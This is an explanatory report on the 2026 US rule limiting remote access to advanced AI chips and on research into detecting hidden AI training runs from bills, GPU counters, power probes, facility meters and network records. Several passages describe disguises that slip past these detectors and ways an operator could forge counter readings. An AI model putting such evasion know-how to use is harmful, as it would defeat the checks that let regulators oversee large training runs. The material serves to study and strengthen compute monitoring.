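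A supplier can check these things before shipping, but data centres take on new customers afterwards, so BIS treats the change of use itself as a transfer. If a data centre in Europe bought its chips for local customers and later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, the operator needs a licence even though no chip has moved. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that this applies even to an operator who had no part in importing the chips, and that American ownership does not exempt data centres abroad. Suppliers who ship without a licence must warn recipients about later changes of use, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

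The rule's text doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because nobody has exported their chips. A Chinese company that rents 1,000 GPUs in Virginia doesn't trigger the rule, although it would if it rented the same GPUs in Germany.

The rule also requires a licence for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the eventual user is. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports each month on the parties, products and quantities. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with a separate exception for certain preapproved companies. The monthly reports should give BIS a record of who received the chips. They don't cover tenants who later rent the chips, so the rule needs its separate control on data centres' customers.

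### Counting to 12 million

Total processing performance (TPP) measures a chip's speed. For a chip that can perform $M$ trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second on numbers $b$ bits long,

$$\mathrm{TPP}=2\times M\times b.$$

TPP includes a factor of 2 because a multiplication and an addition count as two operations. NVIDIA's H100 can perform 989.5 trillion of these multiply-add pairs per second with 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is $2\times 989.5\times 8=15{,}832$. A group's aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPPs of its chips. Since $12{,}000{,}000/15{,}832\approx 757.96$, it takes 758 H100s to exceed the threshold.

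National Law Review calculates that 334 of the newer B200 GPUs would also exceed the new threshold, as would five racks of 72 each. At the 140 kilowatts that one of Microsoft's racks draws, five racks need about 0.7 megawatts, far too little for anyone looking for data centres by satellite to notice. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS had told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. If the GPUs that INF Tech reportedly rented were B200s, they totalled 82.8 million TPP, nearly seven times the new threshold.

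The count includes only the computing power that a data centre makes available to covered companies. A site with 10,000 H100s that rents 700 of them to a Chinese company is below the threshold, at about 11.1 million TPP. Renting 60 more to the same company would put it above the threshold, at about 12.03 million TPP.

BIS also counts across "linked" data centres. The rule describes these, in the passage that Legal 500 quotes, as sites whose facilities are connected by networking infrastructure to "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole". National Law Review quotes a further phrase, which extends this to "digitally-linked infrastructure, not just physically-linked infrastructure". Suppose that a Chinese company rents 400 H100s at each of two sites:

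| | H100s available to covered companies | Aggregate TPP | Above 12,000,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A alone | 400 | 6,332,800 | No |
| Site B alone | 400 | 6,332,800 | No |
| A and B, if linked | 800 | 12,665,600 | Yes |

Whether the customer needs a licensed provider thus depends on whether the sites are linked. Two buildings are clearly linked if one cloud company owns both and moves jobs between them. The link is less clear if two sites have different owners but exchange model weights every half hour, as in the low-communication training methods. The sites work on one model, but each has its own scheduler and they may share nothing else, so it is debatable whether they operate "as a unified whole". Even if they do, each owner would have records of only 400 GPUs, and nobody could calculate the total without matching customers' jobs between providers.

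The law firms also describe the count somewhat differently. WilmerHale refers to the access that covered companies, in the plural, receive at a site, which suggests that two unrelated Chinese tenants with 400 H100s each would together exceed the threshold. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to compute for "a" covered company and advises operators to keep a running total for each customer group. A cautious operator would presumably track both the combined total for covered companies at each site and the total for each customer group.

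TPP measures speed, so the threshold doesn't seem to account for how long a rental lasts. A company that rents 700 H100s for a year gets about 45 times as many GPU-days as one that rents 800 for a week, yet only the second is above 12 million TPP. Ignoring duration makes the rule easier to apply, since an operator knows a contract's TPP when it signs. But anyone estimating the size of a training run would also need the rental dates.

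### What a supplier has to know

The licence requirement depends on "knowledge", which in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking questions. To show that it lacked knowledge, the supplier should obtain information about the data centre's KYC checks and be able to give that information to BIS. The checks should cover whether anyone in Macau or an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls any customer. If the data centre can't or won't supply enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead.

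In the earlier example, a server maker selling to the Japanese provider would have to ask how the provider screens the Singapore reseller. If the provider wants the servers, it then has a reason to ask the reseller about the Thai start-up and its owners. The rule uses the supply of chips to get answers from foreign companies that might otherwise ignore a request from the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already used a similar approach for sales of certain chips to China. The conditions in the Federal Register text of its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) include "rigorous" KYC procedures by the buyer to prevent unauthorised remote access.

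The questions have to cover more than the tenant's ownership. According to Katten, the rule also applies when a customer from an unrestricted country trains models for a covered company, takes part in such training or provides models to that company. If the Thai start-up had no Chinese owners but was training a model under contract for a company in Shenzhen, even a complete shareholder list would not show the connection, and only the start-up's contracts or its own admission would reveal it.

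Katten recommends that data centres obtain statements from customers about their intended uses, including model training, and write contracts that forbid covered use and resale and allow the data centre to audit customers and terminate the agreement. These measures are sensible, but all except the audits depend on what the customer chooses to disclose. A false statement gives the provider grounds to end the contract and may help a prosecutor later, but the provider can't tell from the statement alone that the customer is lying at the time.

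Ownership checks also need updating, since a start-up that is Thai-owned when it signs may be Chinese-owned a year later. National Law Review advises suppliers to check for changes in a data centre's use after delivery as well as before the sale. Host governments could help, because they can demand records that BIS can't. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. Those figures would help with the inventory but wouldn't identify tenants.

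### Existing customers and the older 50% test

Data centres that already provide covered companies with more than 12 million TPP must obtain a licence within 90 days of the rule's effective date to continue doing so. Counting from 19 November 2026, the period ends on 17 February 2027. Operators must have received the licence by then, not just applied for it. WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't specify which prohibition the licence would lift.

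BIS says some of these arrangements were already illegal. A rule of October 2023 restricts exports of advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. BIS now interprets this to include chips in another country if a covered company buys the capacity or is the main remote user, with more than 50% of the data centre's total compute. National Law Review's lawyers object that the 2023 rule did not expressly mention rented compute, and that many companies in China and Southeast Asia will be surprised to learn they have been breaking it for three years. BIS encourages companies that may have broken the rule to report themselves, though Katten suggests they talk to a lawyer first.

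The two tests cover different cases. If a Chinese company rents 250 of the 400 H100s at a small data centre, it has only about 4 million TPP, but the older rule applies on BIS's reading because that is 62.5% of the site. If the same company rents 5,000 of the 100,000 H100s at a larger site, it has only 5% of the compute, but the new rule applies because that amounts to 79 million TPP. An operator therefore needs to know both how much compute each covered customer uses and what share of the whole site that is.

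### The dispute over legal authority

WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the power to impose every part of the rule. BIS relies on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it control exports, but it had advised that providing computational capacity was a service that its regulations didn't cover. BIS had also lobbied for a new law, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed one.

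BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", according to The Vanguard USA. This is plausible when a supplier ships a new server, because the licence covers an ordinary export and is required because of the customer's intended use. The argument looks weaker for chips that have been in a foreign data centre for years. Nothing crosses a border when the operator signs a new tenant, so BIS has to treat the new contract as a transfer of the chip. If a court accepted the argument only for new shipments, suppliers would still have to make enquiries before each sale, but operators could change their customers afterwards without a licence.

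The Remote Access Security Act would settle much of the dispute. It would give BIS authority over remote access to items under its export regulations, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. TIMEWELL adds that the bill would leave the definition of "export" unchanged and create a separate category for remote access, so BIS would no longer have to treat remote access as the movement of a chip. The House of Representatives has passed the bill twice, but it stalled in the Senate both times. WilmerHale confirmed in November 2026 that it was still not law. Unless the Senate passes it before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

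An earlier American plan was closer to what Heim and colleagues had in mind. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, called for American compute providers to identify their foreign customers and to report when those customers trained highly capable models. The Commerce Department proposed a rule to do this in January 2024, but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order a year later.

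Under the 2024 proposal, the government would have received reports of large training runs by foreign customers of any nationality. The 2026 rule requires no such reports, but it requires a licence before certain customers can use the compute. It also applies to foreign providers, because they need American chips. Neither plan covers American customers, whom Heim and colleagues wanted to include for frontier training runs. A safety regulator would learn little from the 2026 rule about most frontier models, because the leading American developers are not covered companies.

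### When the customer's name is not enough

One exception in the 2026 rule requires the supplier to know what the customer is doing as well as who it is. A data centre may provide a covered company with any amount of compute for a "commercial recommender system", provided the data centre reports the arrangement to BIS. Such a system ranks or suggests products and content on shopping sites and social media. It must do nothing else, and anything that generates text, images, video or software doesn't qualify. Katten warns that the rule's introduction seems to contradict the exception, because according to the introduction, operators who serve recommender systems may continue for 90 days but then need a licence.

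If the exception stands, ByteDance could rent thousands of GPUs in Europe to recommend videos to its users, but not to train a chatbot. Its name, parent company, payments and list of GPUs would be the same in both cases. The supplier's report to BIS has to include the customer, the aggregate TPP and the supplier's checks. Somebody would have to look at the workload to find out whether the customer has kept to the permitted use.

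## Telling training from inference

Workload classification means deciding from measurements whether a job is training, inference or something else. Rules that apply only to large training runs depend on it. Scher and Thiergart make it part of what they call compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of its chips' activities, a verifier checks the register, and the operator then has to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. The scheme can tolerate some misclassified jobs, as long as the doubtful ones use few chip-hours in total.

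The evidence ranges from bills, which every provider already keeps, to readings from a meter that an outsider clamps around a power cable. The less intrusive kinds are cheaper to collect, but most of them depend on the operator's honesty.

### Why training leaves a mark

Inference consists of forward passes, in which the model processes tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts the next one. Training also computes gradients in a backward pass and uses them in an optimiser update. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) puts the backward pass at about twice the arithmetic of the forward pass. If inference takes $F$ operations per token, training therefore takes about $F+2F=3F$.

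Energy use may become the most dependable clue, because training takes more arithmetic per token than inference and a developer can't remove that extra arithmetic without giving up the training. But a power meter doesn't measure the number of tokens processed, so an inference server that handles three times as many tokens as a training job may use as much energy. The pattern of energy use over time is therefore a better clue than the total.

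During the optimiser update in a training step, the chip mostly moves numbers to and from memory, so its power draw dips briefly. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found this dip to be the clearest mark of training in their recordings.

Training on many chips also produces a regular cycle in power use, because the chips compute together and then pause to exchange gradients about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites published measurements in which computing takes up 55–80% of each cycle and power falls by roughly 30% during the exchange. Low-communication methods such as DiLoCo remove most exchanges between sites, but the chips within each site normally still synchronise at every step, so the cycle should persist there.

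Inference is less regular than training. Reading a user's prompt ("prefill") uses the chip's arithmetic units heavily, while writing the answer ("decode") mostly waits on memory. A server adds and drops requests at every step, so the steps vary in length.

### Bills and cluster logs

Ansari lists what providers already record for commercial reasons, including chip type, hours used, the network layout between GPUs, power draw and bandwidth use. A customer who books thousands of identical accelerators on one fast network for three months is probably training a model, while one who books small groups of them in twenty cities is probably serving users. These are only guesses, but a provider can make them without looking at the job itself.

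Bills are better at ruling out a large training run than at identifying one. Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold for training at $10^{26}$ operations. Suppose a customer rents 700 H100s for a year and keeps them at their peak 8-bit speed throughout, which is unrealistically good. The total is

$$700\times 1.979\times10^{15}\ \text{per second}\times 3.15\times10^{7}\ \text{seconds}\approx 4.4\times10^{25},$$

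less than half the threshold. The provider can dismiss the case from the invoice alone, unless the customer also rents elsewhere. The order applied similar reasoning to whole clusters, covering those capable of more than $10^{20}$ operations per second with networking above 100 gigabits per second. At full speed such a cluster would reach $10^{26}$ operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days.

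Even a bill large enough to matter doesn't show what the customer did, because ten medium-sized models may cost as much to train as one very large one. Heim and colleagues suggest that customers declare what they are doing and that providers compare the declaration with their own usage data. They consider workload classification "likely feasible" for inference and for large-scale pre-training, the long first stage of training a language model.

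Cluster operators also log how hard their machines are working. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) released such logs from a research cluster with 448 NVIDIA V100 GPUs in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*. They labelled 3,430 jobs and challenged other researchers to identify which of 26 neural networks each job was running, given about 60 seconds of readings from seven GPU sensors. They also tried the task themselves. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, was right 93% of the time on readings from the middle of a job but at most 83% on readings from the start, possibly because jobs look alike while they load their data.

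Ansari says classifiers trained on the MIT data identify AI training with 95% accuracy. The 2022 challenge can't support that figure, because every labelled job in it was a training job. It does show that ordinary monitoring data can reveal the kind of neural network a customer is training. Most rules don't require providers to know this, and some customers would prefer that they didn't know.

### Counters on the chip

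Rahman and Tajdari tested whether a classifier could tell training from everything else. It uses nine readings that NVIDIA's GPUs supply through a standard software library: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent and received over the link to the rest of the server. Software takes the readings once a second, with no measurable effect on the job. A more detailed profiler, which another team used for a similar purpose, added between 1,200% and 5,300% to running time. None of the nine readings contains a customer's weights, code or data.

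The researchers made 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to NVIDIA's B200, totalling about 117 GPU-hours. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. A random forest of 400 trees classified the readings in 30-second windows and was right 98.2% of the time. Shortening the windows to 5 seconds barely changed its accuracy.

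The classifier also transferred well to unfamiliar hardware. When trained on eight GPU models and tested on the ninth, it classified undisguised jobs with at least 99.4% accuracy. A provider could therefore probably add a new type of chip without retraining the classifier from scratch. However, a classifier trained on a single consumer GPU was often less than 50% accurate on data-centre chips.

Nearly half of the training runs (421) were disguised as something else. Over five rounds, the researchers invented disguises and then retrained the classifier on them. Classifiers trained only on undisguised jobs did poorly, and some of the early disguises fooled them almost every time. After retraining, the classifier caught every disguise it had been trained on. On disguises it had not been trained on, which are a more realistic test, its accuracy averaged 92.2% across the 20 families of disguise.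 Accuracy was lowest, at 43–87%, against disguises that the researchers designed with full knowledge of how an earlier version of the classifier worked.

Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the defender has the advantage, especially when a job uses several GPUs. They detected at least 99.6% of disguised multi-GPU training, because traffic between the chips provides extra clues. This is encouraging for detecting frontier training, which can't fit on one GPU. But their largest machine had eight GPUs, so applying the result to big clusters is an extrapolation. The test also favoured the defender because the same two people designed the disguises and the detector, and a developer hiding a billion-dollar run would put more effort into the disguise.

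### When training jobs are rare

A classifier that is 98.2% accurate can still be wrong about most of the jobs it flags. Rahman and Tajdari report a recall of 98.90%, the share of training that the classifier flags, and a false-positive rate of 3.06%, the share of other work that it flags by mistake. Suppose a provider has 1,000 training jobs and 100,000 other jobs, and that these rates hold for whole jobs:

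| | Jobs | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,000 | 989 | 11 |
| Other | 100,000 | 3,060 | 96,940 |
| Total | 101,000 | 4,049 | 96,951 |

Only 989 of the 4,049 flags are correct, or about 24%. In general, if training makes up a share $\pi$ of all jobs, $r$ is the recall and $f$ is the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{r\,\pi}{r\,\pi+f\,(1-\pi)}.$$

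In the researchers' data, over 97% of flagged runs were training, but so were most of the runs overall. At a provider that mainly serves inference, false flags would outnumber correct ones about three to one, and each false flag would lead to questions for a customer who had done nothing unusual.

If the false-positive rate fell to 0.1% and recall stayed the same, the provider would have 100 false flags instead of 3,060, and about 91% of its flags would be correct. The classifier gives a probability, so a provider can lower the false-positive rate by requiring a higher probability before flagging a job, though it will then miss more training. A second check on the flagged jobs would help about as much if it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the classifier's. It would confirm 978 training jobs and only 94 inference jobs. Independence is doubtful, however, because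 an inference job that one check mistakes for training may well be misclassified by the other.

The calculation also simplifies by ignoring that the rates apply to 30-second windows, and a job that runs for a day has 2,880 windows. At 3.06%, an ordinary inference job would have about 88 flagged windows a day, so a provider that acted on a single window would flag nearly everyone. It would do better to use the share of windows flagged, which should be near 3% for a typical inference job and near 99% for training. Averaging could make the classifier far more accurate for long jobs than the table suggests, but it won't help with an unusual inference job that looks like training all day. Nobody has published the error rate for whole jobs at a real provider.

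Filtering by size is simpler. Most jobs at a large provider are much too small to matter to a rule about frontier training, and the provider can use billing records to exclude them before running the classifier. Training probably makes up a larger share of the remaining jobs.

### A probe on the power cable

Whoever controls a server also controls the software that reads its chip counters. That software could report invented numbers, or replay the readings of a permitted job while another one runs, and no improvement in the classifier can fix this weakness.

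Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 instead of using the counters. The probe senses the current's magnetic field, and they sampled its output 10 million times a second for five seconds at a time. They made 930 recordings of undisguised work. These covered 25 non-AI workloads and 17 language models of 4 to 21 billion parameters, each in inference and in three kinds of training. Their classifier first decides whether a recording shows AI work and, if so, whether it is training or inference. It was right 97% of the time on models absent from its training data. Its macro-F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and gives the three classes equal weight, was 0.955.

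The probe was faster than necessary. Most of the useful signal lay below 20,000 cycles per second, and keeping only one sample in 256 barely changed the results, so cheaper equipment might be enough.

They also made 680 recordings of training in four disguises, and tested a classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training in three cases and 48–88% in the hardest, about the same range as Rahman and Tajdari's worst results. Gargiulo and Kulp then added a rule to detect the optimiser update, which raised detection to at least 98%. They wrote the rule after seeing which disguise was evading detection, which makes that result less impressive. However, the disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

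All of these results come from one GPU. The researchers also designed the experiment so that every recording of training contained at least one complete optimiser update. A large model may take longer than five seconds per step, so a short recording could miss the update that the method relies on, though a longer one would capture it.

A probe close to the chip also raises a privacy problem. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which attackers used physical signals of this kind to recover a neural network's structure and weights, and even users' text, so an operator would have reason to ask who keeps the recordings.

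### A meter at the building

Clamping a probe onto every GPU would be a large undertaking at a site with 100,000 of them. Kimpson, Baker and Graham consider a single meter on the power supply of a rack or a whole facility, looking for the beat of synchronised training. A search for one fixed frequency fails because the beat drifts. One slow or overheated chip delays all the others, sometimes for hours. They therefore borrowed a method that sonar operators and astronomers use to follow a wandering tone:

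1. The verifier cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. For each frame $j$, software measures how strongly the power swings at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. The logarithm of that strength, relative to the frame's median, is the contrast $L_{kj}$ at frequency $k$.
3. The software finds the path through the frames with the highest total contrast, minus a penalty for each change of frequency.
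4. It reports training if the path's average score exceeds a threshold.

With $N$ frames and a penalty of $\lambda=1$ for each step between neighbouring frequencies, the score is

$$V=\frac{1}{N}\max_{k_1,\dots,k_N}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{N}L_{k_j j}-\lambda\sum_{j=2}^{N}\left|k_j-k_{j-1}\right|\right].$$

A beat whose frequency drifts still scores well because the path can bend to follow it. An inference trace has power at many frequencies but no single slowly moving line, so its best path scores low. In one example, an inference trace scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91.

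With the threshold set so that 1% of five-minute windows without training would exceed it, the detector found at least 96% of undisguised training, however much the beat drifted in the tests. A fixed-frequency test found 98% when the beat was perfectly steady but only 23% at moderate drift. The meter only needs to take two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

A false-alarm rate of 1% per window is too high for continuous monitoring. A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so an innocent site would have about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues combined the windows instead. For each one they calculated $p$, roughly the fraction of 5,000 innocent windows that scored at least as high, and converted it to

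$$e=\frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}.$$

They multiplied these values together over time and raised an alarm when the product passed 1,000. A typical window without hidden training, with $p=0.5$, multiplies the product by 0.71, while a suspicious one, with $p=0.01$, multiplies it by 5. In 2,000 simulated days without a hidden training run, the method raised three false alarms.

The most effective disguise hid 73% of five-minute windows, but over a day the combined test still caught 87% of the runs that used it. Longer monitoring would add little, because for 25 of the 200 simulated runs the product didn't tend to grow. In small-scale training, this disguise took 93% more compute to reach the same quality, and an alternative took 267% more. The test model had only 30 million parameters, so it is unknown whether large models would need the same proportion of extra compute.

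The main weakness of these results is that they come from simulated power readings. The researchers based their model of training on published measurements, but they had no facility-scale data because it is proprietary. They devised the model of inference themselves and have not checked it against real traces, and the false-alarm rate depends entirely on that model. Real inference may be more regular than the simulation, for example when a company evaluates a model on thousands of prepared questions overnight or dedicates a group of servers to processing prompts. The researchers also note that one GPU's own power controller produced a slow oscillation within the frequency range the detector searches.

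Another limit is that operators may install equipment that evens out a site's power draw, for the sake of the electricity grid. This could flatten the beat in the power draw before it reached the meter, so the verifier would need a meter between the equipment and the chips.

### What total energy can rule out

The beat does not show how much computing took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by the same three researchers, examines whether total energy use could. An operator declares how much work was done, and the verifier compares it with the energy used. This comparison is difficult because the energy used per operation varies with the number format, the values involved, where the chip stores them and the voltage.

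The researchers calculate $\beta$, the largest amount of hidden computing that the meter can't rule out, as a share of what the machine could do in the declared format. Considering energy alone,

$$\beta_{\mathrm{en}}=h\,\frac{r_{\mathrm{hi}}-r_{\mathrm{lo}}}{r_{\mathrm{cov}}}+\frac{\Delta E_0}{r_{\mathrm{cov}}\,C_{\max}}.$$

Here $h$ is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses, $r_{\mathrm{lo}}$ and $r_{\mathrm{hi}}$ are the lowest and highest plausible energy use per declared operation, and $r_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is the lowest energy use per hidden operation. $\Delta E_0$ is the uncertainty about idle power, cooling and other overhead, and $C_{\max}$ is the machine's capacity. In an invented example, the declared work uses half the machine at 1.0 to 1.4 units of energy per operation, hidden work uses at least 0.8, and the overhead is known exactly. Then $\beta_{\mathrm{en}}=0.5\times0.4/0.8=0.25$,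 so the energy measurements could miss hidden work that uses up to a quarter of the machine's capacity. The time left on the machine sets a second limit, and $\beta$ is the smaller of the two.

Measurements on NVIDIA's A100 gave a worst case of 1.16. Values above 1 are possible because chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than others. This worst case is cautious because it combines conditions that may never occur together, but an experiment that matched the energy of honest work still hid at least 0.41. A total energy reading alone is therefore nearly useless as a check on a determined operator. It becomes much more useful if the verifier can re-run the declared work under known conditions, which, with other restrictions, reduced the figure to 0.059.

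Even this assumes that the declared work ran, which the meter can't confirm. An operator could declare a large inference job, never run it, and use all the energy set aside for it on something else.

### Checking work against a declaration

With declarations, a detector can also learn what the permitted work looks like and flag everything else, rather than learn what training looks like. Scher and Thiergart thought classifying chips' activities from measures such as power would probably be difficult against a well-resourced state, but more feasible if the verifier had temporary access to the code and could make correctly labelled recordings.

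*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this approach on one H200 with 23.4 hours of current recordings. The declared work was idling, reading prompts and generating text. The detector, which was given no examples of training, flagged at least 99.9% of the recording windows that contained training, including five kinds of disguised training. On a separate test day, it found all 188 scored episodes of training hidden within declared inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds.

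The detector raised only one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. However, the GPU was running inference for only about half an hour of that time, which is too short to show how often the alarm would go off at a busy provider. The data are compatible with as many as six false alarms an hour. The model had only 168 million parameters, and the tests left out the kind of disguise that had caused earlier detectors the most trouble.

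The method relies on its reference recordings, which can fail in two ways. If they leave out a type of declared work, the detector raises an alarm whenever that work runs. In one test, a reference without idling kept the detector in alarm for 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle. These false alarms are a nuisance, but they show the verifier that something is wrong. A reference that includes training is more dangerous, because the detector then accepts some training as normal and raises no alarm. In one test, recordings that contained about 5% training were enough to make the detector miss one kind of hidden run completely.

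Kimpson therefore recommends that verifiers witness the recordings, make them over several days, and occasionally run known training to check that the alarm still works. Ordinary work varies from day to day, and a reference made from a few minutes of recording on one day flagged 29% of the same kind of inference on other days.

An alarm from this detector indicates undeclared work, which may not be training. The alarm sounded almost continuously for undeclared non-AI work. This suits a treaty that requires operators to declare everything, but would suit a public cloud less well because customers start new kinds of jobs every day and nobody keeps a complete list.

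### Who has to be trusted

Chip counters are adequate for a provider monitoring a tenant. Rahman and Tajdari assume that the tenant controls its own programs but not the host's operating system or hardware, so it can change how its job behaves but cannot falsify the counter readings. That assumption may not hold for a customer that rents whole servers and installs its own operating system.

But when a regulator monitors a provider, or a company that trains models in its own data centres, the party being monitored controls everything between the counter and the report. Rahman and Tajdari say their results would hold only with three protections: a tamper-resistant way to read the counters, signatures on the readings so that nobody can substitute others, and a secure start-up process that prevents anyone from replacing the monitoring software.

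Current chips don't supply all of this. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues write in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) that anyone with full control of the host can reset, forge or suppress the counters. They are also sceptical of NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, which isolates a job from the rest of the server. Researchers have broken it at low cost, and NVIDIA says its protection doesn't cover advanced physical attacks.

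Monfared and colleagues ask what a verifier could still learn if neither the host nor the GPU were trustworthy. Their approach resembles the location checks that time a chip's reply. The verifier sends the GPU fresh puzzles, such as multiplying large matrices or working through a long chain of steps that can't run in parallel, and measures how long the answers take. If $\lambda_{\min}$ is the slowest acceptable rate in puzzles per second, the GPU passes when its average time $\bar T$ satisfies

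$$\bar T\le\frac{1}{\lambda_{\min}}.$$

A late answer to a puzzle suggests that the chip is busy with something else, but this could be either declared inference or hidden training, since both would delay the answer. The puzzles also use power and time that the owner would rather use for paying work.

An outside meter removes the need to trust the chip, but somebody has to install the meter, seal it and make sure that it covers every cable. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the meter would show if someone had tampered with it, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect that a regulator would need continuous monitoring on site.

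| Evidence | What the verifier has to trust | Undisguised work | Hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and usage records | The provider's records | "Likely feasible" for large jobs, according to Heim and colleagues | No test |
| Chip counters (Rahman and Tajdari) | The software that reads and reports them | 98.2% accuracy, including disguised runs | 43–87% |
| Probe on one GPU (Gargiulo and Kulp) | The probe | 97% accuracy | 48–88%, or at least 98% with the added rule |
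| Facility meter, simulated (Kimpson and colleagues) | The meter and its position | At least 96% detected, with 1% false alarms | 27% of windows, 87% of runs over a day |
| Check against declared work (Kimpson) | The probe and the reference recordings | One alarm in 8.8 hours, mostly idle | At least 99.9% of windows |
| Timed puzzles (Monfared and colleagues) | Limits on how fast the chip can solve them | Shows how busy the chip is | No test of training against inference |

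The percentages are not directly comparable because the tests used different hardware, jobs and disguises. The second column matters more for choosing a method. A cloud company that wants to check its tenants could start with the counters it already has and would gain little from a probe. For a treaty between states that distrust each other, the outside meters look more promising, but they have been tested the least at realistic scale.

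### What a correct label leaves open

Even if a provider correctly identifies a job as training, it still doesn't know which model is being trained. A first attempt at training a frontier model and the fine-tuning of an old one may produce the same kinds of signals, though they could have very different consequences. Identifying a job as training also doesn't show that it produced a trained model. Kimpson's detector flagged a run that carried out all the computations of training but discarded every update.

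Labelling a workload as training or inference is also poorly suited to checking some rules. A company using the American exception for recommender systems presumably has to train a recommender before running it, so finding that ByteDance was training something in Europe wouldn't show whether it had broken the exception's condition. The MIT work on recognising types of network is closer to what enforcing that rule requires, but nobody has tested it on this question.

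Power readings and chip counters don't show who a model is being trained for, because they look the same whether a start-up is training its own model or one under contract for someone else.

Facility meters and chip counters each measure a single facility or chip, so they can't show whether another site is taking part in the same job. Seferis and Fist propose a way to catch runs divided among providers, but Rahman and Tajdari point out that it relies on each provider to classify its own jobs reliably. Traffic between data centres might show which sites are working together.

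Reinforcement learning makes training harder to tell from inference, because a site can contribute to training while doing only inference. *TensorHub* describes a job split between data centres. Even a perfect classifier at the site that generates text would correctly label the work there as inference. Counting the whole run would require knowing that this site was exchanging generated text and updated weights with another. Rahman and Tajdari don't include reinforcement learning in their list of training types, so their results give little guidance even for a job that does training and inference on the same chips.

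## What addresses and routes reveal

Sites working on the same job have to exchange data, so they need addresses on some network. Engineers have long used public records of internet addresses and routes to work out who runs a server and roughly where it is. For AI services, these records usually show only where a request enters a company's network, and the chips that process it may be in another country.

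### Names, addresses and routes

An IP address is a number that routers use to deliver data to a machine's network connection. Five regional registries allocate blocks of addresses and publish the holder of each block. A large cloud company holds millions of addresses and assigns them to customers along with servers. The registry therefore lists the cloud company, and only that company's logs show which customer had an address at a given time. Machines inside a data centre mostly use private addresses, which don't identify them outside it.

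The domain name system (DNS) converts the name of a service into one or more IP addresses. The owner of the name chooses these addresses and can give users in different countries different ones, or change them every minute. A DNS record shows where the owner currently wants to receive traffic.

The internet consists of tens of thousands of autonomous systems. They use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to their neighbours which blocks of addresses they can reach, and through which other networks. Several public projects archive these announcements, so a tracker can look up which network an address belonged to on a past date and which other networks that network connected to. The routes don't give physical locations, though, and a big cloud company may use a single autonomous system number on several continents.

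Traceroute lists the routers on the way to an address. It sends one packet that the first router has to discard, another that the second has to discard, and so on. Most routers return an error message that reveals one of their addresses. The DNS name of that address often contains a city or airport code. Some routers don't reply, and a tunnel can make a long chain of them look like one step.

IP geolocation databases use registry entries, operators' own reports, router names and measured delays to estimate where an address is. They are usually right about the country of a home connection but less reliable for data centres, where the entry may give the location of the owner's head office. Some cloud companies publish which addresses belong to each of their regions. These lists are better evidence, but a region such as Northern Virginia contains many buildings, and the lists don't show which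 one an address is in.

### Where the trail of a request stops

Suppose that a user in Warsaw sends a question to a chatbot whose model runs on GPUs in Sweden:

1. The user's laptop looks up the name of the service. DNS returns an address that belongs to a content delivery network, a company that receives traffic on behalf of other companies at sites around the world. Thousands of unrelated services may share the address.
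2. The delivery network announces this address from many cities at once, a technique called anycast. Routers take the user's packets to a machine in Warsaw. A user in São Paulo would send packets to the same address and reach a machine in São Paulo.
3. The machine in Warsaw ends the user's encrypted connection and opens a new one to Frankfurt, where the AI company rents cloud servers. A load balancer there picks one of several hundred servers.
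4. The GPUs in Frankfurt are busy, so the server passes the question over a private link to Sweden.

An outsider with all the usual tools would learn only about the first two steps:

| Method | Result | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| DNS | A shared anycast address | The entry point that the AI company chose |
| Registry and BGP | The delivery network and its autonomous system number | The company that receives the traffic |
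| Traceroute | Routers between the laptop and a machine in Warsaw | The entry point nearest to this user |
| Geolocation database | Possibly the delivery network's head office | The holder of the address |

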